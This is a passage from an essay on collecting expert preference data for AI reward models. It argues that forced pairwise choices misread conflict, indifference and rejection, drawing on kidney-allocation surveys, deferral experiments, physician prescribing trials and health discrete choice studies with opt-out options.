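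The objection does have some force when choices come in a series. Suppose the oncologist can choose L+ or F on Monday and picks F. On Tuesday, when L+ is no longer available, she switches from F to L. Neither choice breaks Sen's rule, yet the patient ends up with L when he could have had L+, which is better. Someone who ranked all three treatments and stuck to the ranking would not make this mistake.

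But she can avoid it without a ranking, by taking her earlier choices into account. Andersson and Herlitz mention consistency with previous choices as an example of a further criterion that may apply when the main ones don't settle the choice. A hospital might likewise adopt F as its standard treatment so that similar patients receive similar care, and its doctors could follow that policy without believing that F is better. An AI developer may need a policy too, but it would be better to choose one openly than to let it emerge from clicks that the experts were forced to make.

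### How a torn expert comes to look careless

Benavoli and colleagues show what happens to the data when an expert with two objectives has to answer anyway. They assume that she picks the option with the higher weighted average of her two utility functions, w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂. Since she has no settled weight, w varies slightly from one answer to the next around a mean of t, and a number s determines how tightly the weights cluster.

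Let d₁ be the first option's advantage over the second on u₁, and let d₂ be its advantage on u₂. When s is large, the probability that she picks the first option is approximately

Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) ), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the bell curve. The top of the fraction is the first option's average advantage. The bottom is the amount by which that advantage varies as her weight changes.

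The oncologist makes no mistakes, because whenever one option is better on both objectives she picks it, whatever weight she happens to use. But the formula for her choices has the same form as Thurstone's formula for a judge with one objective and fluctuating impressions, a difference in value divided by an amount of noise. Someone who sees only her clicks will therefore conclude that she has one objective and makes mistakes.

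Apparent noise is largest for pairs in which each treatment is better on a different objective. The following examples use the two scores from the table, with t = 0.5 and s = 25, so τ = 0.1. For L against F, d₁ is 60 and d₂ is −60. The average advantage is zero, so she picks each treatment half the time. For L+ against L, both advantages are positive, so she always picks L+. For L+ against F, d₁ is 62 and d₂ is −50, so by the formula she picks L+ about 70% of the time.

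No Bradley–Terry scores can match all three results. An even split between L and F requires equal scores. If L+ nearly always beats L, its score must be far higher than both, so it should nearly always beat F too. This mismatch is visible only if the dataset includes L+, because with L and F alone, the even split looks the same as indifference.

Ok and Tserenjigmid give a starker example of the same pattern. A person picks x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always picks y over z. Indifference can't explain this, because if x were equal to both y and z, then y and z would be equal. A much more natural explanation is that the person can't compare x with either of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid warn that their test is crude, since it uses only whether a person ever picks an option, not how often. Someone who picks x over y 99% of the time could formally be indifferent, but more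 likely prefers x and picked y by mistake the other 1% of the time.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give another reason why the standard formula misses conflict. They add up the evidence for each option separately. If there is little evidence for either, the person is indifferent, as she might be about whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If there is strong evidence for both, she is in conflict, as she would be if the choice were between her mother and a thousand strangers. Suppose the evidence for two options is 0.03 and 0.01 in one case, and 0.40 and 0.38 in another. The difference is 0.02 both times. Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley–Terry model and its relatives correspond to a special case in which only this difference counts, so any indecision is treated as noise.

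Treating conflict as error can affect decisions as well as scores. Benavoli and colleagues study a simplified game in which an AI assistant may act on its own, do nothing, or let a human decide. If the assistant is certain of what the human wants and believes that she makes random mistakes, leaving the decision to her is never its best option. A rational person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look like someone who makes random mistakes. When the researchers let a rational person report that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is never worse than acting alone or doing nothing.

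This argument depends heavily on the assistant being certain about what the human wants. An assistant that knows it may be wrong about this can have good reason to defer even to someone who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also conclude that current alignment methods are "flawed from the start" because they force people to choose. That is a fair criticism of asking an expert which of two answers is better overall, but it is too sweeping, because comparisons of a single quality don't create this kind of conflict.

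### Follow-up questions

A developer can't question an expert about every pair, but could ask a few short questions about a sample of the pairs that experts find hard or disagree about. The answers would separate most of the cases.

The first question should be "Is there anything you would need to know before choosing?", because it is quick to ask and the answer may make further questions unnecessary. A physician who asks for the patient's weight, or what "better" means, is undecided. She should get an answer and then see the pair again. If she says she has lost concentration, she should see the pair again another day.

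Asking the expert what each option is better at helps to separate conflict from indifference. The oncologist will immediately say that L gives the patient three more months and F keeps him out of hospital. Someone who thinks two options are equally good, or can't see any difference between them, will have much less to say. This test isn't conclusive, since two options can have different strengths and still be exactly equal.

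The developer should use the small-improvement test, asking the expert about each option in turn, "If this one were slightly better, would you choose it?" If she says yes to both, the options are equal or very nearly so. If she says yes to L but no to F for a similar improvement, she probably leaned towards L already. If she says no to both, she may find them incomparable, provided that the improvements were large enough for her to care about. When the options are written answers, the developer can actually make the improvement, by correcting a small error or adding a useful sentence, and then show her the new pair.

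Asking "How much better would it have to be?" gives the developer useful information even when the oncologist can't rank the original pair. If she says that she would choose L once it required fewer than 28 days in hospital, her answer sets an upper limit on how many days of life she might trade to avoid one day there. An even split between L and F would have suggested a rate of exactly three days of life per hospital day, which she never endorsed.

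## What happens when people may decline to choose

Adding an abstain button to a forced choice takes less time than asking follow-up questions. It lets people decline to choose for any reason. Researchers have tried this with hypothetical kidney transplants and with real headphones. In similar experiments, physicians could either prescribe a new drug or leave a treatment plan as it was. Only the physicians were experts, and none of the participants were judging AI answers.

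### A coin flip for a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked lay people in the United States which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants saw each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. The researchers told them that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who misses out will probably die within a year.

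Everyone answered the same 15 questions. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient every time, while a second group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". On each question, the same patient got the most votes in both groups, and the researchers called that patient the majority patient.

The forced group cast 751 votes for majority patients (83.4%) and 149 for minority patients. The other group cast 581 votes for majority patients and 74 for minority patients, and chose the coin 275 times (about 30% of its answers).

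You could estimate the result of a forced choice from the second group's answers alone in two ways. Dropping the coin flips gives a majority share of 581/655, or 88.7%, which is too high. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 718.5/930, or 77.3%, which is too low. McElfresh and colleagues reject both methods at the 1% significance level. Their test treats all the votes as independent, although each person cast up to 15 of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that level suggests.

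Each repair relies on an assumption about what undecided people do when they have to choose. If we drop the flips, we assume that undecided people would split as the decided voters did, with 89% for the majority patient. If we halve the flips, we assume that undecided people would click at random. To reach the forced group's 83.4%, about 195 of the 275 flips (71%) would have to become votes for the majority patient. So the people who wanted to flip a coin probably leaned toward the majority patient on average, though less strongly than the people who chose. This calculation assumes that the two groups were alike and that offering the coin flip didn't change anyone else's vote.

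Counting every flip as 71% of a vote for the majority patient wouldn't solve the problem, because the questions differ too much.

| Question | Forced votes | Votes with a coin (majority, minority, flips) | Majority share if forced | Share with flips dropped | Share with flips halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 to 22 | 31, 5, 26 | 63% | 86% | 71% |
| 10 | 54 to 6 | 22, 5, 35 | 90% | 81% | 64% |
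| 12 | 54 to 6 | 51, 3, 8 | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| All 15 | 751 to 149 | 581, 74, 275 | 83.4% | 88.7% | 77.3% |

(The paper prints 2 flips for question 1, but its totals require 26.)

With about 60 people in each group, the percentages for any single question are imprecise. Even so, dropping the flips gives a result 23 percentage points away from the forced-choice result on question 1, and splitting them evenly between the two options gives one 26 points away on question 10.

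Questions 10 and 12 show most clearly what a forced choice can hide. The vote was 54 to 6 on both, so a Bradley–Terry model would put the two patients in each question the same distance apart, ln(54/6) or about 2.2 points. But 35 of 62 people wanted to flip a coin on question 10, and only 8 of 62 did on question 12.

Forcing people to choose can produce a nearly unanimous vote on a pair that most of them would leave to chance. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. Apparently, most people were willing to use one drink to break a tie but didn't think it should decide who lives. The researchers suggest that a survey that forces a choice may therefore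 be biased against people who drink more than average.

If two AI replies to a patient are equally sound but one has a slightly warmer greeting, nearly every physician might choose the warmer one. The reward model would then learn to treat the greeting as a large advantage.

### Reasons for flipping

McElfresh and colleagues wanted to know why people chose the coin, so they turned several explanations into formulas. Each formula gives a score to each of the three possible answers: S₁ for choosing the first patient, S₂ for choosing the second and S₀ for flipping. The probability of answer r is then

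P(r) = e^(S_r) / (e^(S₀) + e^(S₁) + e^(S₂))

so people usually give the answer with the highest score, but not always.

The simplest explanation is that people flip when they value the patients nearly equally. This model sets S₁ = u₁ − u₂, S₂ = u₂ − u₁ and S₀ = λ, where u₁ and u₂ are the values a person places on the two patients and λ is a threshold that differs from person to person. If λ is 1, a person who values the patients at 5 and 4.5 flips about 55% of the time, compared with about 12% if she values them at 5 and 2.

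The other models change the condition for flipping:

- **Two poor options:** both patients fall below a threshold. This is close to an expert's rejection of two unacceptable answers.
- **Two good options:** both patients are above a threshold, and the person doesn't want to turn either away.
- **Large difference:** one patient is worth much more than the other. The researchers included this model for completeness, since it seems to get things backwards.
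- **Conflict:** neither patient is better than the other on every feature by at least some margin.

A second study tested the models. Each participant, again a lay person from Mechanical Turk, judged 40 random pairs of patients. Of the 132 people who had the coin option and passed the attention checks, 26 never used it, and the researchers left them out. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted the models to 20 answers and checked how well each model predicted the other 20.

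The small-difference model predicted best for 29 people, or 27%. The model with two good options predicted best for 22, the large-difference model for 11, the model with two poor options for 8, and the conflict model for none. A small neural network predicted best for 30 people, but unlike these models it doesn't explain why a flip happens, and it predicted poorly for many of the other people. A standard choice model predicted best for 5 people and random guessing for 1.

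Small differences are therefore the best-supported explanation, but they account for only about a quarter of the people who used the coin. A developer who treats every abstention as a tie would misread many of the others. It is hard to say how many, because 20 answers is little data for fitting a model and the leading models predicted about equally well.

The failure of the conflict model doesn't rule out the idea that people abstain because they are torn between objectives, because the model defines a clear winner very strictly. It scores a patient by her smallest advantage on any feature, so a patient who is 30 years younger but has one more drink a week gets a negative score. Most people can easily make that trade. The oncologist with two cancer treatments could make many trades too, and hesitated only when the answer depended on a rate of exchange she hadn't settled. McElfresh and colleagues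 present their formula as one possible model of conflict.

Flanigan and Si define conflict as strong evidence on both sides and describe their model of it as a hybrid of the small-difference model and the model with two good options. In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, those two models best fitted 51 of the 106 people, and some of the 51 may have been in conflict in this sense. The study also could not have detected strict incomparability, because the researchers assumed that each person could place every patient on a scale of value.

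The researchers fitted the same models to 132 people who had no coin. The small-difference model was best for 26 people and the large-difference model for 31, and their typical accuracy was the same to two decimal places. It would therefore be hard to tell from forced answers alone whether a person would abstain on close calls or on lopsided ones. The model with two good options, which had done well in the other group, was best for only one person. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may stop thinking this way when they have to choose, or that the assumptions about how undecided people behave under a forced choice may be wrong.

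The 30% rate of coin flips is also a poor guide to how often experts would abstain from judging AI answers, because a coin flip leaves the decision to chance. Some people may think a lottery is the fair way to choose between two lives, and others may not want to be responsible for a death. A physician who declines to rank two answers about apixaban isn't leaving a patient's treatment to chance.

### Thinking aloud

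Interviews can show hesitation even when people do choose. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements and noted that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed their opinions during the interview.

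Flanigan and Si later went through the transcripts of these interviews, in which each participant had talked through three comparisons aloud. They looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth, hedging, self-correction and discomfort with choosing. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

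Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one such sign in their speech, far more than the six whom Keswani and colleagues counted as uncertain. The difference probably comes from the breadth of the coding, since people who think aloud often hedge or correct themselves even about decisions they find fairly easy. Eight of the 20 showed signs of indecision on at least two of their three comparisons, which may be more telling because a single slip of the tongue would not explain it.

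### Are the remaining choices more reliable?

If people can abstain when they are unsure, the choices they do make should contradict one another less often. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) at the University of St Andrews, using five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset from each menu, and the other could also select "I'm not choosing now".

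One in four participants won the headset they finally chose from a randomly selected menu. Deferring the choice on that menu cost a winner £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and switching to a different headset later cost £4 or £6. About a third of the participants who could defer did so at least once, and this group deferred on nearly half of the menus.

A person is inconsistent if she picks headset X from one menu that includes Y, and Y from another menu that includes X. Across the two experiments, 57% of the people who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The gap was about the same size in each experiment but was statistically significant only in the combined data.

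Much of that gap arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The researchers corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus and subtracting the share who were consistent by luck. That share was close to zero for the forced group and about 10% for the group that could defer. After the correction, the scores were 57% and 61%, and the gap had shrunk from 14 percentage points to about 4.

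The benefit of being able to defer was concentrated among participants who scored as more indecisive on a questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 47% of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. In the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. These percentages don't include the correction for luck, which might reduce the first gap considerably.

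Costa-Gomes and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to comparing AI answers, because every question offered just two options. Participants at the University of Alicante chose between pairs of money lotteries. Those who deferred were more consistent than the others, but the group that could defer was no more consistent overall than the group that had to choose.

Practice may narrow the gap too. In the headset experiments, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu among people who had to choose. Excluding everyone's first five choices reduced the 14-point gap to 8 points. An annotator who has already compared hundreds of answers might therefore benefit less from being allowed to decline than someone new to the task.

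Consistent judgments can also be inaccurate. A physician who always prefers the longer answer will never contradict herself, but she will be wrong whenever the shorter one is better. The case for letting experts abstain should therefore rest mainly on the information their abstentions provide, and only a little on the hope that their other answers will be less noisy.

### Language models rarely take the coin

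Developers also use language models to compare answers, so it matters whether these models will decline to choose when they can. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked several models released in 2024 and 2025 who should receive a kidney, and let them choose a coin flip instead. The models hardly ever chose the coin flip. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less often than people did.

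To test whether the models were avoiding the words "flip a coin", the researchers tried four alternatives: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare under every version.

Training can make a model abstain more often without teaching it when to do so. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the choices that McElfresh's 132 participants made in the second study, training on 30 answers from each person and testing on 10. None of the models had expressed indecision before training, and afterwards they chose to flip a coin fairly often. But more than 60% of their flips came on questions where the participant had chosen a patient. On more than 75% of the questions where the participant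 had flipped, the models did not.

Some of this mismatch was unavoidable. The models were given only the two patients and nothing about the participant they were supposed to imitate, and different people flip for different reasons. Two simpler systems, trained only on these data, predicted about 65% of the answers, and the best fine-tuned language model did about as well. Newer language models may behave differently. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model judge has a firm preference just because it could have abstained and didn't.

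### Would experts avoid the hard cases?

One reasonable objection to letting experts decline to choose is that they may abstain whenever a pair is difficult. Their time is expensive, and a developer hires them mainly for the pairs that other people can't judge. If they skip those pairs, the developer ends up paying expert rates for only the easy judgements.

In a rough check using the first kidney study, lay people were no more likely to flip a coin on the questions that divided opinion. In the group with a coin, flips made up 29% of answers to the five questions on which the forced group was most divided, compared with 30% for the other ten. People sometimes flipped the coin even on questions where the forced group nearly agreed, such as question 10.

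Experts with professional habits might behave differently, and one experiment suggests that they do avoid difficult choices. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, sent family physicians in Ontario a description of a patient with osteoarthritis, and 287 replied. The Incidental Economist's *JAMA Forum* post describes the patient as a man with chronic hip pain. Some physicians could either refer him to a surgeon or refer him and also start him on ibuprofen. Others had a third option, to refer him and start him on piroxicam, a similar drug.

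When one drug was available, 47% of the physicians prescribed it, but only 28% prescribed either drug when there were two. This is odd because a physician who thinks ibuprofen is better than no drug has no obvious reason to change her mind when piroxicam becomes available. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it so hard to decide between the drugs that they prescribed neither. The researchers reported similar effects among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding on carotid artery surgery, and among 41 members of Ontario's parliament deciding on hospital closures.

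The result became influential, and Collins (2025), in *More options, more action*, counted 622 citations of the paper. If the result held generally, an expert comparing two similar answers might well press "can't decide" to avoid a choice she could have made.

But it has not held up well when other researchers repeated the experiment. For *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias* (2006), Roswarski and Murray sent an osteoarthritis scenario to primary care and emergency physicians at Indiana University's medical centre. Of the 192 who replied, 54.5% prescribed a new drug when one was available and 56.0% when two were.

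Roswarski and Murray did find the old pattern among physicians who didn't supervise medical students. Of these, 33% put off prescribing when there was one drug and 63% when there were two. Physicians who supervised students showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suggest that supervision and experience protect physicians from the bias. That may be true, but they also looked at experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education. With so many factors examined, a single subgroup result with a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence.

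The largest test of the idea found the opposite effect. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, a trial published in 2025, Altinger, Maher and colleagues gave two scenarios to 402 primary care physicians in the United States. One was an updated version of the hip patient, and the other was a patient with chronic back pain who had asked for three more days of the opioid oxycodone. When the physician started to order oxycodone, an alert suggested a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), the class that includes ibuprofen. The control group saw one alternative in each scenario, and the other group saw two or more.

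Physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of their decisions when there was one and in 62.1% when there were several.

| Study and patient | One drug offered | Two or more offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1995, hip pain | 47% | 28% |
| 2006, hip pain | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| 2025, hip pain | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| 2025, back pain | 30.5% | 56.4% |

(The abstract of the 1995 paper gives the prescribing rates as 72% and 53%. Altinger and colleagues give 47% and 28%, and The Incidental Economist also reports that 72% chose referral alone when there were two drugs. The abstract's figures therefore appear to be the shares of physicians who prescribed nothing new.)

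Random clicking could produce a rise like the one in the 2025 trial, since two of the three options are then alternatives. But random clicking would keep raising the figure with each extra drug, to 75% with three alternatives and 80% with four. In the back-pain scenario, physicians chose an NSAID 55% of the time when offered two, 59% when offered three and 55% when offered four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the NSAIDs together, and that seeing several may have made the group more noticeable or looked like a recommendation.

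Women made up 58% of the trial group with one alternative and 41% of the other, a bigger difference than random assignment usually leaves, and the researchers did not adjust for it. But the link between gender and prescribing would have to be strong to explain an effect of 18 percentage points, and it is even less likely to be masking an effect as large as the one from 1995. The evidence now goes against the claim that physicians generally stick with the existing plan when they have more than one alternative.

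### Similar drugs create little conflict

This doesn't show that physicians will choose when they are torn, because the trial's options involved few trade-offs. Altinger and colleagues deliberately picked NSAIDs with similar risks, benefits and dosing schedules, so that no drug was obviously better or worse, and asked the physicians to assume that all the options cost the same. A physician who thinks two drugs are equally good can choose either one without giving anything up.

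Physicians in both groups may have faced a real conflict between the opioid the patient had asked for and the NSAIDs the alert suggested. The trial measured what happened when the researchers added more drugs of the same kind to one side.

The earlier studies of the hip patient have the same limitation. Ibuprofen and piroxicam are both NSAIDs, and Roswarski's *Human decision-making in medicine* describes the two drugs in its replication as "equally attractive". All three studies therefore tested whether physicians decline to choose between nearly equal options. None involved a trade-off like the oncologist's between survival and time in hospital. A better test would add a drug that relieves pain more effectively but carries a higher risk of bleeding, and count how many physicians then prescribed nothing new.

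### From prescribing to annotation

Sticking with a treatment plan is also different from abstaining. A physician who renews the oxycodone has chosen a treatment, and she may think it is the best one. Even in a patient survey, opting out usually means going without the treatments on offer. When an expert declines to rank two AI answers, no patient gets a worse treatment as a result. The expert may therefore abstain more readily than a physician would leave a patient without a new drug, but the prescribing experiments can't show how much more readily.

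In the 1995 study, a physician who liked ibuprofen and piroxicam equally had no way to answer "either". If some physicians chose neither drug for this reason, that option would have let them say what they thought. An annotation tool can offer a separate button for "equally good", so that ties aren't recorded as "can't rank these".

How annotators are paid could affect abstention more than psychology does. The physicians in the 2025 trial judged two scenarios for about $22, while an annotator may judge hundreds of pairs and earn a fixed amount for each. If abstaining takes two seconds and reading both answers takes five minutes, some annotators will abstain without reading. Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged participants for deferring, and about a third of those who had the option still used it. A developer could instead make abstaining take more effort by asking annotators to write a sentence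 explaining why.

If some of the abstainers were made to choose afterwards and their choices agreed with those of other experts, that would not necessarily mean they had known the answer all along and were avoiding the work. On question 10 in the kidney study, people agreed almost perfectly when they had to choose, but more than half of those who could flip a coin did so, possibly because the only difference they could find was too small to justify the decision.

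An expert's written reason for declining to choose is more useful than a forced choice because it can help separate a near tie from a conflict. An expert who can't write anything specific about either answer may not have read them. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, even a general report of indecision helped an algorithm learn a person's priorities from fewer questions, so an honest abstention can still be useful.

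## When neither option is acceptable: evidence from health studies

Someone who refuses both options may still know which is better. A woman invited to bowel screening might prefer a clinic one hour away to one two hours away, and go to neither. She would pick the nearer one without hesitation if she had to go, so the clinics aren't equal or incomparable to her. Those terms describe how two options relate to each other, whereas "unacceptable" describes how an option relates to something else, in her case staying at home. Similarly, a physician can firmly rank two answers about apixaban and still refuse to send either to the patient.

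Health economists have studied this problem closely because patients can turn down treatments and programmes. Nearly all the participants in the studies below were patients, donors or members of the public, not experts.

### How a discrete choice experiment works

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which participants choose among described options. Researchers use the choices to infer how participants weigh the options' features, called attributes. The values an attribute can take are called levels. In *Preventing rheumatoid arthritis*, Harrison, Spooner and colleagues (2019) described preventive treatments by five attributes, including the reduction in risk and the way the patient takes the drug. Each attribute had three levels, which makes 243 possible treatments. Nobody could judge them all, so the researchers used a statistical design to pick 18 pairs and showed nine of them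 to each participant.

The analysis assumes that a person gives each option i a utility

U_i = β₁x_i1 + β₂x_i2 + … + ε_i

and picks the option with the highest utility. Each x is the level of one attribute, each β is the weight of that attribute, and ε_i is a random term for everything the researcher can't observe. Let V_i be the utility without the random term. Under the usual assumption about ε, the probability of choosing A over B is σ(V_A − V_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

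Many surveys add an opt-out such as "neither" or "no treatment". It enters the model as a third option with a utility of its own, V₀. Campbell and Erdem (2018), in *Including opt-out options in discrete choice experiments*, explain that the simplest method is to add a constant γ to this utility. The constant covers whatever the attributes leave out, such as a general dislike of clinics. The probability of choosing A then has the same form as in the kidney study's models:

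P(A) = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B) + e^(V₀))

If both programmes improve by the same amount, people become less likely to opt out. In a forced choice, the same improvement would not affect the choice, because only the difference between A and B matters. The opt-out therefore gives the scale a reference point.

### Two towns

Suppose a health service is considering two screening programmes. Programme A prevents 5 deaths per 1,000 people, costs each person €40 and requires 60 minutes of travel. Programme B prevents 8 deaths per 1,000, costs €60 and requires 120 minutes of travel. People value each death prevented at 0.2 points and subtract 0.02 points for each euro and each minute of travel. A is then worth 1.0 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −1, and B is worth 1.6 − 1.2 − 2.4 = −2.

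In the first town, staying at home is worth 0. In the second town, people feel strongly that they ought to go for screening, so staying at home is worth −3. The formulas give these results:

| Question | Programme A | Programme B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, both towns | 73% | 27% | not offered |
| With an opt-out, first town | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| With an opt-out, second town | 67% | 24% | 9% |

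When forced to choose, people in both towns favour A by the same wide margin, but two thirds of people in the first town would attend neither programme. A health service that saw only the forced choices might build clinics in the first town that stood mostly empty.

Researchers often omit an opt-out from choice experiments. In *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments*, Brain, Jadambaa and Kularatna (2022) reviewed 27 choice experiments on screening, nearly all for cancer, and found that 12 had no opt-out.

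### Diabetes patients and lifestyle programmes

In *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014) asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes, aged 35 to 65, to imagine that their general practitioner had advised them to join a lifestyle programme for a year. The programmes differed in their diet plan, exercise schedule, consultations, expected results and cost. Each patient made nine forced choices between two programmes and the same nine choices with "none" as a third answer. About half the patients saw the forced choices first.

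When patients could opt out, only 54% chose a programme on average. Of the patients, 21.4% opted out every time (the paper's results section gives 21.6%), and 22.8% never did. The forced choices could not reveal this, because every patient had to pick a programme.

The relative weights changed much less. In both versions cost mattered most, followed by expected results, the type of consultation and the exercise schedule. Dividing the weight of an improvement by the weight of cost shows how much a patient would pay for it per year.

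| Improvement | Weight, forced | Weight, with opt-out | Worth, forced | Worth, with opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg more weight loss | 0.75 | 0.76 | €77 | €98 |
| Individual consultations instead of groups of ten | 1.10 | 1.04 | €114 | €134 |
| General exercise schedule instead of a flexible one | 0.43 | 0.15 | €44 | €19 |
| €100 lower cost | 0.97 | 0.78 | €100 | €100 |

Only the difference for the exercise schedule was statistically significant, but it could matter to someone designing a programme. A general schedule came out slightly ahead in the forced choices, while one that a coach tailors to the patient came out slightly ahead when participants could opt out. Both leads were uncertain.

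Opting out didn't always mean that a patient found the programmes unacceptable. Patients with less education opted out more often, and so did patients who saw the opt-out before the forced choices. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest that some people opted out because the task was hard, and that practice with forced choices made it easier. Alternatively, people who had already named a favourite nine times may have felt some pressure to stand by it. The researchers didn't ask patients for their reasons, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

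Dislike of lifestyle programmes must explain a good part of the refusals, however. Before seeing any choices, 53.6% of the patients had said they would probably or certainly not join any such programme. Leaving these patients out of the analysis barely changed the results, so they apparently weighed a programme's features much as the others did.

Only 31% of the patients who received the questionnaire returned it. People with no interest in lifestyle programmes were probably less likely to reply, so the true share of refusals may well be higher.

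### Blood donors in China

*Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found almost no difference between forced and unforced choices. In the study, 477 people in Shandong province who had given blood in the past year compared packages of non-cash incentives, such as a health examination, a small gift or the right to name a family member as a future recipient of blood. The weights of all the attributes were close in the forced and unforced analyses, and their order of importance was the same.

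These donors hardly ever wanted to opt out. The opt-out constant was −9.82, which, taken literally, means that a typical donor would prefer an average package to none by odds of about 18,000 to 1. Wang and colleagues point out that everyone in the sample had already shown they were willing to give blood. Including an opt-out adds little information when nearly everyone finds nearly every option acceptable.

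The survey's design also made the two analyses likely to agree. Each donor first picked one of two packages and then chose between that package and opting out. The second answer couldn't reverse the first, so the analyses could differ only because of the donors who opted out. The Dutch patients, by contrast, judged the programmes anew each time.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Neither found a drastic change in relative weights, and the larger changes appeared among the patients, who often wanted to refuse. To learn whether an opt-out matters for a new group, a researcher first has to find out how often people in that group would use it, and a forced choice can't show that.

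### Weights without uptake

Campbell and Erdem recommend an opt-out for any study that aims to predict how many people will take up a treatment or service. They accept that it may be unnecessary if the aim is only to measure how people trade one attribute for another.

A forced choice gives the right weights for a programme's users only if the people who would refuse it have similar tastes. Suppose 65 out of 100 people would not attend any screening. When forced to choose, 50 of them pick programme A because it is less trouble, and 15 pick B. Of the other 35 people, 10 would attend only A and 25 only B. A wins the forced choice by 60 to 40, but two and a half times as many people would attend B.

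Readers could easily mistake the preference weights in a recent study for estimates of demand. Sun and Xu (2026), in *An information ecology approach to preferences for online medical consultation platforms*, asked 417 Chinese adults to choose between two paid consultations, with no option to refuse both. They did this partly because, they say, users must often choose between the available services rather than abstain. Yet their paper starts by observing that many people are reluctant to pay for online consultations at all. Its estimates can show how much more someone would pay for a doctor whom other people recommend, but not whether that person would pay for any of the doctors.

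Harrison and colleagues could estimate demand because they let participants choose "no treatment for now". They surveyed 288 Americans who were at higher risk of rheumatoid arthritis because a parent, sibling or child had it. The participants opted out in 33% of answers. The researchers predicted that 84% would take hydroxychloroquine, a daily pill with mild side effects, but that fewer than 6% would take any of the biologic drugs, which patients receive by injection or drip. Part of that gap may reflect competition between drugs, because hydroxychloroquine was the only drug in the model for people without symptoms, while the model for people with joint pain included all the drugs.

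### Asking twice

Harrison and colleagues used a dual-response design, as did Wang and colleagues. It splits each task into two questions:

1. Which of these two treatments do you prefer?
2. Would you take the one you chose, or no treatment?

A dual-response question asks a person which of two treatments she prefers and, separately, whether she would take either, so someone who refuses both still shows which she finds less bad. When "neither" is simply a third answer, anyone who picks it tells the researcher nothing about how she weighs the attributes. Veldwijk and colleagues suggest dual response because it removes one temptation to opt out, which no longer saves her the effort of comparing the treatments.

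The design has also worked with professionals. *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* asked people who work in health care which of two ways of assessing health apps they would recommend to their organisation, then gave them the option of recommending no assessment at all. This is closer to an expert's judgement of an AI answer than a patient's choice is, because the participants were deciding what would be good enough for others to use.

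Someone who refuses the treatment she prefers would presumably refuse the other one too, so a single extra question identifies a rejection of both. But if she accepts her preferred treatment, the researcher doesn't learn whether the other would also have been acceptable. Finding that out takes a separate question about each option. Dual response also doesn't help when someone finds the two treatments incomparable, because she still has to pick one before she reaches the second question, and that pick may be arbitrary.

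Asking twice may also encourage refusal. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*, a review of methods from market research, warns that people may turn down more products when the acceptance question directly follows the forced choice. It describes a proposal to ask all the forced choices first and the acceptance questions later. The review says the two-question design stops people from always opting out. That is too optimistic, since 29 of the 288 people in the arthritis study refused treatment all nine times.

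Whether people refuse both options also depends on what "no treatment" means. Campbell and Erdem simulated people with fixed tastes who chose between two medicines and an opt-out, and changed only the description of the opt-out. When it had no benefits, side effects or costs, the simulated people picked it 45% of the time. When it had the features of a basic medicine, with some side effects and a cost of €1, they picked it about 20% of the time. Survey designers therefore need to tell respondents what will happen if they choose neither option. If a physician rejects two AI answers, the patient might get no reply, a standard warning or a call from a nurse, and the physician's standard for rejecting both answers may depend on which of these will happen.

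### States worse than dead

Researchers who put a value on health face the same problem, with death as the reference point. Many health systems measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. A year in a state valued at 0.5 counts as half a year in full health. A state with a negative value is worse than being dead, so extending someone's life in that state counts as a loss.

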